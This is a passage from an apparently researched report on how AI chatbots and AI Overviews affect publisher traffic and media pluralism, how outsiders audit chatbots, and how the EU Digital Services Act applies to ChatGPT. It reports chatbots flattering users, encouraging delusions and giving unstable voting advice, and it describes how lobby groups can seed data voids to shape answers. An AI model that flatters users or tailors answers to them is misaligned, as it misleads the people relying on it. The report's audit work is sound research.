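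These figures don't show that the overviews caused the drop. Google shows overviews mostly for questions and longer queries. Someone who asks how long a reactor takes to build may want one number and leave without clicking, with or without an overview, whereas someone who types "county planning office" is trying to reach a website. The gap remained after Chapekis and colleagues adjusted for the wording and length of queries and for each person's habits, but they couldn't adjust for what people wanted. They also collected the results pages in April, weeks after the searches, so some people may not have seen the overview the researchers later found.

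Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, avoided this problem by running an experiment. In January and February 2026, just over 1,000 Americans installed a browser extension for two weeks. For one randomly chosen group, it removed AI Overviews and moved the links up to fill the space. Another group saw Google as usual. Google had an overview to show in about 42% of searches. In those searches, people clicked on outside websites an average of 0.61 times when the overview was removed and 0.38 times when it was shown, so overviews cut clicks by 38%. They also raised the share of these searches that led to no outside click from 54% to 72%. In searches where Google had no overview to show, the two groups behaved alike, as expected if the overviews caused the difference.

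The whole effect came from searches with the overview at the top of the page, where Google usually puts it. In those searches, the first ordinary link got 0.12 clicks per search instead of 0.23. If the local newspaper held that spot for 1,000 searches about the plant, it would get about 120 visitors rather than 230. Across all searches, with or without an overview, people clicked on outside sites nearly a fifth less often. Clicks on ads didn't change measurably.

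People who no longer saw the overviews were just as satisfied with Google as people who still saw them, and over 95% of both groups either noticed no change or weren't sure. Agarwal and Sen take this as a sign that the overviews divert visitors from websites without benefiting users much. But their survey didn't test what people had learned, and those who found an answer with less effort may not have thought to rate Google more highly.

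A third group had to use AI Mode for every search. They clicked on outside sites 0.36 times per search, compared with 0.52 for people using Google as usual. But many people in the AI Mode group dropped out or installed software to avoid it, so the result describes those who kept using it.

*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) estimated how Google's AI Overviews affected one large site, Wikipedia. Google made AI Overviews standard in the US in May 2024 but didn't start doing so in the EU until early 2025, so the study compared search visits to roughly half a million English articles with visits to the same articles in German and French. By the end of 2024, visits to the English articles had fallen by 5.45% relative to the German ones and 4.82% relative to the French ones, or about 100 million visits a month. Other papers, including *Measuring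 Google AI Overviews*, quote the same researchers' earlier estimate of about 15%, which this October 2026 version replaces.

The 5% fall for Wikipedia is smaller than the 38% in the experiment because the Wikipedia figure includes many visits that overviews couldn't have affected. Only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the US. If overviews appeared in 42% of American searches and cut clicks in those searches by 38%, the expected fall would be 0.40 × 0.42 × 0.38, or about 6%. If they appeared in only 18%, as in the Pew data, it would be about 3%. The two studies are therefore roughly consistent, though Wikipedia may lose more or less than other sites.

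Some sites may gain from AI Overviews. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite a study that found more comments and commenters in Reddit communities after the overviews arrived, perhaps because the overviews link to Reddit more often than its usual search ranking would suggest.

There is less evidence on clicks from chatbots themselves. In *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, Reeves (2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. This figure is self-reported, so it isn't comparable with Pew's browsing records and may well be an overestimate.

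### How outsiders try to influence answers

For as long as search engines have sent websites visitors, website owners have designed pages to rank well, a practice called search-engine optimisation. The version aimed at chatbots is called generative engine optimisation, and Carragher reports that publishers are already changing their strategies to compete for AI citations. An outsider has to get a page into the results that the model retrieves and then get the model to use it.

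Search engine optimisation still helps a page get retrieved. In Zhang and colleagues' data, when an AI system and a search engine returned the same site, its most common position in the search results was first. Whether the model then uses the page seems to depend more on how it is written. The pages that AI systems cited were easier to read than those the search engines returned, had slightly more structured layouts and linked to more outside sources. *Answer Bubbles* found that pages with words like "because" and "definitely" contributed more to the summaries, and openly subjective pages contributed less. These are correlations, so rewriting a page along these lines might not get it cited. Still, they suggest that a lobby group that wants to influence a chatbot would do better to publish something in the style of an encyclopedia than to copy the Polish party that spread its Facebook posts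 by making them more negative.

This works best on subjects with few good sources, which researchers call data voids. Suppose (with invented numbers) that 100 independent pages discuss the general safety of reactors, and a lobby group adds five of its own. If a chatbot picked three of the 105 pages at random, the chance that at least two came from the lobby group would be about 0.5%. Now suppose that only four independent pages discuss how the planned plant would affect the local river, and the group adds five on that subject. The same chance would be about 60%.

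Search engines have data voids too, but a page of ten links can show all nine pages about the river, including the four independent ones. A resident might notice that the other five come from the same organisation. A chatbot's answer based on three sources can hide this. A capable model could also detect the shared origin and discount the repeated pages, but it is unclear how reliably current chatbots do so on obscure local subjects.

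A shortage of independent sources can affect a whole language. Carragher found that questions in Russian led to 5.3 times as many citations of Russian state media as questions in English, and questions in Mandarin led to 2.5 times as many citations of Chinese state media. Across 16 countries, when people asked in the national language, AI systems cited state-controlled outlets about as often as their share of readers would predict, but cited commercial outlets of similar size only 61% as often as predicted. State outlets therefore had an advantage mainly because AI systems cited their competitors less than expected. Most of this pattern came from Russia and China.

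Governments also have a motive to write for chatbots. In July, Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026) reported that chatbots were using a sanctioned Russian outlet as a source. In September, Euronews' *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (2026) reported similar findings by the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders. A citation alone doesn't show that anyone planted the page for a chatbot to find, since an answer may cite a state outlet only to report what its government claims.

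### Whether the threat to media pluralism is greater than with search

Media pluralism means that people can get news from many independent owners with different points of view. The traditional worry about search was that rankings determined which outlets people found. So far there is no good evidence that AI answers have made this worse. They draw on a wider range of websites than Google's first page does. They appear to rely more heavily on a few news outlets, but this reliance might turn out to be no greater than that of search results.

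Carragher is more worried and compares AI Overviews with a merger. In October 2026 Paramount Skydance bought Warner Bros. Discovery, which put CBS News and CNN under one owner and raised Carragher's measure of US news concentration by 9.9%. If every Google search went through AI Overviews and readers' attention followed the citations, the measure would rise by 33.3%. But overviews appeared in fewer than half of the searches in Agarwal and Sen's experiment, and people rarely open the sources that overviews cite, so visits are unlikely to follow citations that closely. The scenario makes more sense as an estimate of whose reporting would shape the answers.

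The threat to publishers' income, by contrast, is clearly greater than it was with search. AI Overviews reduce visits to publishers' sites because they answer the question themselves, whereas earlier services that collected links, such as Google News, mostly helped publishers. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan point to studies of Spain, where news sites lost visitors when Google News became unavailable. At least half of the pages that AI Overviews cite carry display ads, and Interface expects outlets that depend on advertising to suffer more than those with subscribers or public funding. Publishers have complained to regulators in the UK and the EU.

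None of these studies has followed publishers long enough to show whether lost visits lead to less reporting. If they do, subjects that already had few sources will probably lose the most. In the town, the local paper may be the only outlet that paid someone to work out what the plant would cost. With search, the paper earned more as more people read its estimate. Now every chatbot could cite the paper's figures to residents who never visit its website, and a regulator who measured pluralism by counting citations would think the paper was doing well.

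## How outsiders test feeds and search engines, and what changes with chatbots

Anyone can count the newspapers a chatbot cites by asking it questions and saving the answers, but it is much harder to find out what it tells someone who has confided in it for a year. Researchers had similar trouble with feeds and search engines, and have mostly relied on five methods: scraping, sock-puppet audits, browser panels, data donation, and experiments run with the company. They can use all five on chatbots, but most are then more expensive or provide weaker evidence.

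### Scraping

Scraping means using software to send a service many queries and save the results. It works well on search engines because results vary little from person to person, so one saved page represents many people's searches. *Answer Bubbles* scraped all its Google results as they would appear from one location in Urbana, Illinois, which was enough to establish which sites dominate the first page. Scraping doesn't show who is searching, what they would have typed, or what they go on to read.

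One saved answer from a chatbot is much less representative. In *Challenges of Auditing*, Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4 each of 50 health questions three times, in fresh sessions with no stored memory. On average, two answers to the same question shared only 17–18% of their cited pages, but the conditions, tests and referrals they mentioned overlapped by about 62%. An auditor therefore needs to repeat each question more times to study a chatbot's sources than to study its advice.

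The number of repeats is easy to calculate. Suppose an auditor wants to know how often a chatbot mentions cost overruns when someone asks whether the town should build the nuclear plant. If the true share is *p* and the auditor asks *n* times, the estimate will fall within this distance of the truth 95% of the time:

margin of error = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

The margin is widest when *p* is 0.5. Reducing it to 5 percentage points then requires an *n* of 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.05², or about 385. An audit of 20 questions, 4 chatbots and 5 languages has 400 combinations, so it needs 154,000 replies for one persona (one kind of user). Comparing a supporter of the plant with an opponent takes about four times as many replies. There are two personas, and each needs about twice as many runs because both estimates contain error. Measuring the gap between them to within 5 points takes 769 runs per persona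 for each combination, or 615,200 replies in all.

Auditors need far fewer replies if they accept less detailed findings. Twenty runs of each question are enough to estimate the average across all 20 questions to within 5 points, which cuts the number of replies from 154,000 to 8,000. Twenty runs can also reveal large omissions. If none of the 20 answers to a question mentions cost overruns, the true share of answers that mention them is probably below 14%. Precise figures for one question and small differences between groups of users take many more replies to measure, and a test for filter bubbles may need both.

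Chatbot results are also harder for other people to check than search rankings, because no public page shows the answer the researcher got. *AI Pandering* partly addresses this by publishing all its conversations, so readers can at least check how the researchers interpreted them.

### Two audits of election questions

States United's *AI and Elections* shows that AI answers can be flawed even when the questions are simple. The American group asked ChatGPT and Google's AI Overviews questions such as how to register to vote and who was running for governor. In the first round, in autumn 2025, 8.2% of ChatGPT's replies and 6.9% of Google's contained a factual error. In the main round of 402 replies, in January and February 2026, the group found no factual errors. The rounds covered different states and questions, so the difference between them isn't an exact measure of improvement. But ChatGPT's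 lists of candidates for governor were incomplete 88.9% of the time, which an audit that looked only for false statements would have missed.

The group also wanted to test personalisation, using a Google account with a history of browsing sites that question election results. Around 2 February, Google began answering many election questions with a list of links instead of a summary. All 79 replies to this account came on or after that date, so the group had no wording to compare with what an anonymous user had received. It could compare only the links, which were similar. Summaries of election questions reappeared on some later days and vanished again, while spot checks on other subjects still produced summaries.

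Asking from both accounts at the same time would have kept a change partway through from distorting the comparison, though it couldn't have brought the summaries back. The group asked Google's AI why the format had changed, and the answer included accuracy, publishers' concerns and making search more profitable. That is weak evidence of Google's motives, since a model's answer may not reflect why its maker changed a product.

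The second audit took place during Hungary's 2026 parliamentary election. Simon's *What Happens When AI Gives You Voting Advice?* describes how the civil liberties group Liberties wrote five sets of beliefs, each matching one party's positions, and asked ChatGPT and Gemini which party suited a voter with those beliefs. Both often chose the wrong party. They usually recognised supporters of the governing party, Fidesz, but often directed supporters of Tisza, which won the election, to other parties. Identical prompts sometimes produced very different answers. The Dutch data protection authority had also concluded that chatbots consistently fail as voting aids, according to the University of Amsterdam's *Don't ask AI for election advice* (2025).

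Liberties ran each test ten times. That is enough to show that the answers are unstable, a serious fault in something people use as a voting guide, but not enough to measure how often a chatbot gets a party right. A chatbot that is right half the time can easily score anywhere from two to eight out of ten by luck, so a modest difference between two chatbots, or between two parties, would mean little.

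### The app and the programming interface

Most large audits use the API, a programming interface that lets software send questions straight to a model, rather than the chatbot app. The API is fast, and it lets researchers control settings that the app hides. *Answer Bubbles*, for example, set GPT's randomness to zero, which makes answers steadier but less like the ones people get. The API also leaves out the company's system prompt and the user's stored memory unless the researcher supplies something similar.

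Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical questions to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both the API and the app, within seconds of each other. Accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the API on average, and answers were slightly more consistent. One test measured whether a chatbot sides with whoever is telling the story of a quarrel, even when the story is reversed. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28 points better through the API than in the app, so an API audit would have understated how much the app flatters users.

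The team tried to fix this by adding copies of the app's system prompts that circulate online to each API question. Consistency fell to about the app's level, but the gap in accuracy hardly changed. They couldn't tell what caused the remaining difference, because companies don't reveal everything that happens between the user's question and the model, or even whether the app and the API use the same version of the model.

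The gap between the API and the app can also go the other way. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, in which a simulated user described conspiracy theories or delusions. GPT-4o scored almost twice as badly through the API as in the app on their measure of behaviors such as flattery and encouraging delusions. GPT-5 scored somewhat worse in the app. Because the direction of the gap differs between models, researchers can't measure it once and correct for it afterwards.

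Updates make this harder still. In August 2025, another team had run the same 14 scenarios on GPT-5 through the API and recorded about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour. By October the ratio had roughly reversed under the same model name. Both models are old now, but companies can still change current models without renaming them.

Testing the app avoids the first problem but is slow. Wang and colleagues limited themselves to 150 questions every three hours to avoid straining the services or triggering their bot defences. At that pace, collecting 154,000 replies would take 128 days, or 32 days if the auditor tested the four chatbots in parallel. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in the middle of their own, much smaller study, which ran from early March to late May 2026. Companies' terms of service may also forbid automated use of the app. Kirgis and colleagues had research assistants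 copy and paste every message by hand.

### Artificial users

In a sock-puppet audit, researchers create artificial users who differ in one trait, such as their politics, and compare what the platform shows each of them. If everything else is the same, that trait explains any difference beyond chance. The tests of YouTube with automated accounts worked this way. They can't show how many real people behave like the puppets.

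A puppet on YouTube only has to watch and click, but one testing a chatbot has to hold a conversation. Timoneda used a fixed script, which kept the conversations comparable but couldn't respond to what the chatbot had just said. *AI Pandering* used a language model to play the user. The model could respond, but every conversation then took its own course, so a difference in results between two personas might come partly from what their simulated users happened to say.

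These simulated users may not closely resemble people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on the same tasks. The simulators were too cooperative and too alike, and they rarely showed realistic frustration or ambiguity. Assistants therefore completed more tasks with them than with people. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) attributes this to training. Companies train models to be perfect assistants, and the models remain orderly and helpful when they play the user. A model trained specifically to imitate users gave more realistic results. *SimulatorArena* (2025), however, concludes that simulators built from detailed user profiles can be an effective, cheap substitute for people.

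These studies looked at practical tasks, where a cooperative user makes the assistant look better than it is. In a political audit, simulated users can make it look worse than it is, as the insistent ones in *AI Pandering* probably did. Kirgis and colleagues hadn't calibrated their simulated user on real conversations, and it behaved unrealistically. In one conversation, it kept chatting while it reported calling a crisis line, riding in an ambulance and arriving at a hospital.

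Real people can also ask the auditor's questions from their own accounts. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, had 800 users of ChatGPT and Gemini paste in the same 13 prompts and send back the replies. Tesla appeared in 93% of the API's answers to a prompt asking for companies to recommend, but in only 35% of the answers to real users. The team then tried to reproduce this variety by giving the model a short description of an invented user, which produced more variety than real accounts did, or a stranger's old conversations, which produced less.

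The models in that study are old, and most of the prompts were about topics such as films and haircuts. But the method is well suited to studying what chatbots tell residents about the nuclear plant. Several hundred residents could paste in "Would the plant lower our electricity bills?" and separately report whether they support the plant. The answers would reflect whatever the chatbot had stored about them, which no simulation can be guaranteed to reproduce. But because the researchers choose the question, the method can't show what residents ask when nobody is studying them.

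### Browser panels and donated conversations

A browser panel records what volunteers do online. Chapekis and colleagues used one to show that people rarely open the sources in an AI Overview. Software on the volunteers' devices logged nearly 2.5 million page visits in a month, including 91,121 to Google's search pages. The researchers could then fetch the results pages because the web address of a Google search contains the query. A ChatGPT conversation also has an address, but normally only its owner can open it. A browser panel could therefore show that a volunteer spent ten minutes on ChatGPT and then visited the local paper's website, but not what ChatGPT wrote.

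Data donation, in which users give researchers copies of what they saw, can fill that gap. Milli and colleagues' study of Twitter depended on users sharing their feeds. This method is in one way easier to use with chatbots than with feeds, because chatbots keep a written history of both sides of the conversation. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them.

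Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, paid 300 people to request their ChatGPT histories and donate them. The histories contained 825,000 exchanges going back to December 2022 and recorded which model wrote each reply. The share of conversations in which users took up at least one of ChatGPT's suggestions about where to go next rose from about 11% in the early data to almost 50% by the end. A scripted audit could have counted the suggestions but not how often people accept them. But a donated history doesn't show what ChatGPT would have told somebody else who asked the same thing.

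People who donate their conversations may also differ from those who don't. In the project that supplied data for *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026), 767 of 2,884 participants finished the study and donated their ChatGPT histories. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) compared donors with non-donors among users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with fictional characters. Donors had used the service for longer and confided in it more, and people with higher well-being were less likely to donate. Researchers can adjust only for the differences they have measured.

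Researchers can use public collections of chats without recruiting anyone, but these collections also have gaps. WildChat contains 4.7 million conversations from a free service whose users agreed to publication. According to Karnam and colleagues, nearly 95% of those users had just one conversation, so researchers can learn little from the collection about how a long history affects answers. People may also have held back because they knew strangers would read their messages. Another collection, ShareGPT, contains only conversations that users chose to share.

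### Why conversation logs matter more than search logs

Search logs are valuable mainly because they show what people typed and clicked. Anyone who knows the query can produce something close to the original results page. With a chatbot, the last question often makes no sense by itself. *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (2026) estimates that about half of what a user is asking for at the end of a conversation appears only in earlier messages. For example, a user might ask "So should they build it?" after twenty minutes of discussing a mortgage and a child's asthma. An auditor who sends only that question from a fresh account is testing a different request, and without a log of the conversation, nobody can know what the user was told.

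The same details make logs dangerous to share. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, studied the ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed every message flagged as stating traits such as the user's age, gender or religion, then had a language model guess those traits from the rest. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age group. It erred systematically, classifying half the women as men. For 212 of the Indian users, the researchers also had Google and YouTube histories. Searches revealed more about religion and income, while chats revealed more about age, education and voting preference.

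Deleting names is therefore not enough, and researchers also have to control who can read the logs. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of donated histories from the same four countries, plans to let academics apply for part of its data under an agreement that forbids identifying anyone. CDT's *Grounding AI Policy* (2024) proposed that companies share chat logs through data clean rooms, secure systems in which researchers can analyse records without taking them away. These controls protect users but make it harder for a second team to check the first team's work.

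### Studies run with or by the company

Only the company can change what a random sample of its ordinary users sees and then follow them. Meta did this with Guess and colleagues around the 2020 US election, when they tested a feed that showed the newest posts first. But the company can also change the product partway through the experiment, as Meta did then. Browser extensions let outsiders run smaller experiments, as Piccardi and colleagues did on X, but only on people who install them. A chatbot company could run an experiment like Meta's by switching off memory, or reducing flattery, for a random group of users, then surveying them and a comparison group a year later.

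So far, companies have mostly published analyses of their logs. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) used conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot and, to protect privacy, reports only averages and totals over more than 200 users. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) estimates from a sample of real traffic that less than 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies show any sign of political bias. Outsiders could not produce or check this estimate without the conversations behind it, which OpenAI did not publish.

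The estimate is also less reassuring than it seems, because it covers all replies, and most have nothing to do with politics. If one reply in 200 were political (an invented figure), 0.01% of all replies would be 2% of the political ones. At a billion replies a day, 0.01% would be 100,000 replies. OpenAI graded the replies with its own model and left web search out of the evaluation. The evaluation also scored each reply separately, so it could miss a chatbot that gave supporters and opponents of the plant different but individually reasonable answers.

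Anthropic has gone further in giving outsiders access. In August 2026 it presented a pilot in which external researchers study how people use Claude, using a system that groups similar conversations and has AI models summarise each group. Auditors commissioned by Anthropic couldn't identify any user, but *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) showed that summaries from this kind of system can still leak private details. Summaries are also better for studying what people ask about than for checking whether two users received different facts, which requires comparing individual answers.

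### What outsiders can find out alone

| Question | What outsiders can establish | What only the company's records can show |
|---|---|---|
| Does the chatbot make errors or leave out a major argument? | Yes, by repeating the question in the app | How many people received such an answer |
| Does it answer differently once users state their politics? | Yes, for artificial users and volunteers | How often this happens across all users |
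| Does a long history slant its answers? | Partly, from pasted prompts and donated histories | What the software stored and when it used it |
| Did an update change its answers? | Yes, if they had tested it before the update | What the company changed and why |
| Does the company train it to bring users back? | No | The training rewards and launch decisions |
| Does a year of use change people's opinions? | Only among volunteers | The effect on a random sample of ordinary users |

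Outside tests can prove that a chatbot is capable of a certain behavior, but they are poor at showing how often it occurs in ordinary use. For some faults, the frequency doesn't matter. If a chatbot gives the wrong registration deadline in a third of test runs, the company should fix it no matter how many people have asked about it. Frequency matters a great deal for flattery or political tailoring, because these are much smaller problems if they occur only with very insistent users than if they occur with everybody.

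Researchers still need outside tests when they can request internal records, because the tests help them work out what to ask for. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) reports that, as of September 2026, regulators had not approved any requests for non-public data under the DSA. An auditor who found that a chatbot left out the plant's cost overruns in 300 of 385 runs could limit a request to how many people asked about the plant last month and how many of their answers mentioned the overruns.

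## What the Digital Services Act requires of chatbots, and what access it has given

Researchers can use the DSA to request internal data only from services that the European Commission has designated as very large online platforms or very large online search engines. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. OpenAI had reported about 159.1 million average monthly users of ChatGPT's search feature in the EU, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A “Very Large Online Search Engine” In The EU*. The threshold for designation is 45 million. OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the extra duties that come with designation, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

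ChatGPT is one of 28 designated services and the first generative AI service among them, as Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* points out. Some other AI answers were already covered because they are part of a designated service, such as AI Overviews in Google Search and Grok in X. Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform* quotes a Commission source saying the conclusion about ChatGPT would have been different if it had been part of a social network, as Grok is. The rules for a chatbot's answer therefore depend partly on which product the chatbot is part of.

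### Whether composing an answer counts as search

Article 3(j) of the DSA defines an online search engine as an intermediary service that takes a query on any subject, searches "in principle, all websites", and returns "results in any format" in which people can find information about what they asked for.

The case for including ChatGPT relies on the words "in any format". Six months before the designation, Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argued that the drafters never required links, so a paragraph composed from web pages is also a result. Lorente and Gardhouse's *Between search and platform* (2026) finds support in recital 119 of the AI Act, the EU's separate law on AI systems. The recital treats a chatbot that searches the web and combines what it finds into a single output as one way of providing a search engine. Recitals aren't binding, but this one describes ChatGPT's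 answers based on web searches almost exactly.

The term "intermediary service" is harder to apply to chatbots. The DSA lists three kinds, all of which carry or store information that a user has provided. Lorente and Gardhouse quote a 2023 argument by Hacker and colleagues that a company offering a generative model isn't hosting anyone's information, because the model produces the text, not the user. Lorente and Gardhouse reply that ChatGPT also stores users' prompts and the custom versions of ChatGPT (custom GPTs) that paying users build and share. But they concede that the answers themselves don't meet the definition of hosting.

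This objection would also exclude Google, which doesn't fit the three kinds neatly either, even though the DSA plainly covers search engines. If a court accepts that Google is an intermediary, it will have difficulty excluding a ChatGPT answer composed from web pages. No court has ruled on the point yet. Zalando and Amazon have challenged their designations as platforms, lost in the EU's General Court and appealed, according to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026).

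The Commission could also have called ChatGPT a platform. The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine* explains why that might have suited OpenAI. Platforms are generally not liable for what their users upload, a protection known as "safe harbour". That label would have suggested that ChatGPT's answers were somebody else's content that OpenAI merely stored.

### Chat without web search

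Lorente and Gardhouse cite an estimate that ChatGPT searches the web for 46% of queries, so it would answer more than half from what the model learned in training.

It isn't clear whether the strictest duties apply to those answers. The Next Web gives the example of someone who asks ChatGPT to name the candidates in a local election and then discusses whom to vote for. The DSA should now cover the first exchange but might not cover the second. The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine, but that doesn't settle which of its answers count as search. The Commission had not published the full decision when The Next Web reported on it.

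The legal text partly supports a narrow reading. Article 3(q) defines a search engine's users as people who submit a query and see information "indexed and presented" on its interface, and a model answering from training has no index in the ordinary sense. Lorente and Gardhouse argue that the model's parameters serve the same function as an index, since they store knowledge and produce it on request. The comparison is strained because an index leads back to a page that somebody wrote, while knowledge stored in parameters, as they acknowledge, can no longer be traced to particular sources.

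Vermeulen and Lemoine offer a better argument, which doesn't depend on chat being search. Under Article 34, a designated company must assess risks from its service "and its related systems", and they think the chat function could count as a related system. They also note that the Commission designated Snapchat because of its social networking, not its messaging, and didn't split the service into separate parts.

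The way ChatGPT works strengthens this argument. The same model, trained on people's preferences, usually writes answers both with and without search, and it determines when to search. If a resident asks whether the town should build the nuclear plant, ChatGPT might search the web one day and answer from training the next. OpenAI couldn't properly assess whether its search-grounded answers flatter users without examining the training that also shapes its other answers. But this argument is about what the law ought to mean, and OpenAI could still submit an assessment that covers only search.

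### Which duties apply to a search engine

Some of the DSA's best-known rules apply only to online platforms. The table compares the duties most relevant to chatbots, using the text the Council of the European Union issued in 2022 and the later published wording for Article 38.

| Article | Duty | Binds very large search engines? |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | Don't design the interface to deceive or manipulate users | No |
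| 26 | Label each ad and say who paid for it | No |
| 27 | Explain the main criteria a recommender system uses | No |
| 28 | Protect the privacy, safety and security of minors | No |
| 34, 35 | Assess systemic risks and reduce them | Yes |
| 37 | Pay for an independent audit every year | Yes |
| 38 | Offer an option not based on profiling | Yes |
| 39 | Publish a searchable repository of ads | Yes |
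| 40 | Give regulators and researchers access to data | Yes |

Article 27 requires Facebook to explain in its terms and conditions why people see what they see. It applies to "providers of online platforms" and doesn't mention search engines. The law firm Freshfields divides the duties the same way. As the provider of a search engine, OpenAI therefore doesn't have to publish the criteria ChatGPT uses to select sources.

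Classifying ChatGPT as a search engine also leaves it outside the specific rules on manipulative design and the protection of minors. Christel Schaldemose, a Danish member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the DSA, told reporters that ChatGPT was "much more than a search engine", and named emotional dependency and addictive design as risks that the strictest duties might miss. Regulators can still address these risks through the duty to reduce systemic risks, which include harm to minors and to mental health. But they would have to argue about whether OpenAI's measures were adequate, whereas Article 25 bans manipulative design outright. Other consumer law, including rules against disguised advertising, still applies to ChatGPT.

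Some of the missing rules might apply to custom GPTs. Users can publish them for anyone to find, so Lorente and Gardhouse think this part of ChatGPT already meets the definition of a platform. Article 27 would then apply to the directory of custom GPTs, but not to the answers that most people read.

### Risk assessment and mitigation

Under Article 34, OpenAI must assess four groups of risks at least once a year: illegal content; harm to fundamental rights, including media pluralism; harm to civic discourse, elections and public security; and gender-based violence, together with harm to public health, minors, and mental and physical well-being.

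Most worries about chatbots fit on this list. ChatGPT could harm civic discourse if it omits the case against nuclear power from its answers across a country. Citing very few newspapers bears on media pluralism. Flattery could come under well-being, and under civic discourse if it makes people surer of their political views. OpenAI must also consider regional and linguistic differences, which matters because chatbots cite different sources in different languages. But the law covers systemic risks in the EU, so a slanted answer about one town's nuclear plant probably wouldn't qualify unless it was part of a wider pattern.

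The duty fits less well with how companies update chatbots. A company must carry out a new assessment before it deploys "functionalities that are likely to have a critical impact" on the risks. A voice mode or a memory feature is clearly a functionality. The GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT flatter its users is a harder case, because it changed the training without adding a visible feature. OpenAI could say that such an update introduces no new functionality. A regulator could answer that it changes how the service affects people more than most new features would.

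Under Article 35 the company must then reduce the risks with "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures. Some of the law's examples, such as changing the service's design and testing its algorithms, suit a chatbot. Others, such as handling complaints about illegal posts faster, have little to do with text that the company's own model writes. The company proposes the measures, so their effect depends largely on how strongly the Commission challenges them.

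The public may not see OpenAI's first risk assessment until spring 2028, because the first audit can take up to a year and companies then have three months after receiving the audit report to publish the related assessment. By then, OpenAI will probably have replaced the models the assessment describes.

### Audits

OpenAI will have to pay for the audit, but Article 37 limits its influence over the auditor. The auditor can't have sold OpenAI related non-audit services in the year before the audit, can't audit it for more than ten years in a row, and can't take a fee that depends on the result. OpenAI must give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises. The auditor's opinion is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If it is anything other than "positive", OpenAI has a month to say what it will change or why it won't.

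Auditors sometimes reject a company's reasoning, but the company can carry on regardless until the Commission acts. In this year's reports, FTI Consulting found the pornography site Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running, after Pornhub again refused to check ages across its whole site, according to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026).

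In an audit of a chatbot, the auditor's right of access could matter more than the final grade, since the auditor could read the company's launch reviews. But the auditor checks compliance with the law, and the DSA sets no standard for how balanced an answer must be. An auditor could give OpenAI a good grade for a thorough process even if a political scientist would object to many of its chatbot's answers.

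### The option without profiling

Article 38 requires the largest services to offer at least one version of each recommender system that isn't based on profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate someone's traits or interests. The Council's 2022 text mentions only platforms, but the published wording, reproduced in Prighter's *Article 38 Recommender systems*, also mentions search engines, as does the German version in Lexmea's *Art. 38 DSA*.

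Article 3(s) describes a recommender system as one "used by an online platform", so OpenAI's lawyers could argue that a search engine never has one. A court would probably reject that reading, because it would make the reference to search engines in Article 38 pointless. OpenAI could more plausibly dispute whether writing an answer amounts to suggesting or prioritising "specific information". Choosing three newspapers to cite surely does, and deciding to mention cost overruns before jobs probably does too, although that decision is much further from the ranked lists the drafters had in mind.

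The obvious way to comply would be to offer a chat that ignores stored memory. ChatGPT could then no longer use what a resident said last spring about being out of work, but it could still adapt to what the resident says now. In Timoneda's tests, the simulated users revealed their politics within a single conversation. A chatbot has to use earlier messages to make sense of later ones, so no company could remove all adaptation and still offer a conversation. Whether that adaptation legally counts as profiling may depend on whether the model merely follows the discussion or infers what sort of person is asking.

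### Ads

Article 39 will require OpenAI to publish a searchable repository of the ads in ChatGPT and keep each ad there for a year after it last appeared. Each entry must show the ad, who paid for it, when it ran, how the advertiser targeted it and how many people it reached. If the ad was aimed at particular groups, the entry must also give figures for individual EU countries.

Outsiders could use the repository to find out whether an energy company had paid to reach people in regions with planned reactors. They couldn't see the conversations in which the ads appeared, so they couldn't tell whether an ad for a reactor builder followed a question about electricity prices or, much more troublingly, a frightened question about radiation. The repository also covers only content that somebody pays to promote. If OpenAI tuned ChatGPT to keep people talking so that they saw more ads, as Brady and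 Finkel fear, every entry could be accurate without revealing the tuning.

### What regulators can demand

The Commission and the Irish media regulator, which supervises OpenAI in the EU, can demand any data they need to check compliance. They can also require companies to explain the design, logic and testing of their algorithms. They could use these powers to obtain the training and launch records that would settle whether OpenAI optimises ChatGPT for engagement. Regulators may use the data only to monitor compliance and must protect trade secrets, so the public might learn what they conclude but not see the evidence.

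### Two routes for researchers

Researchers have separate rights under Article 40, and the procedure depends on whether the data are public.

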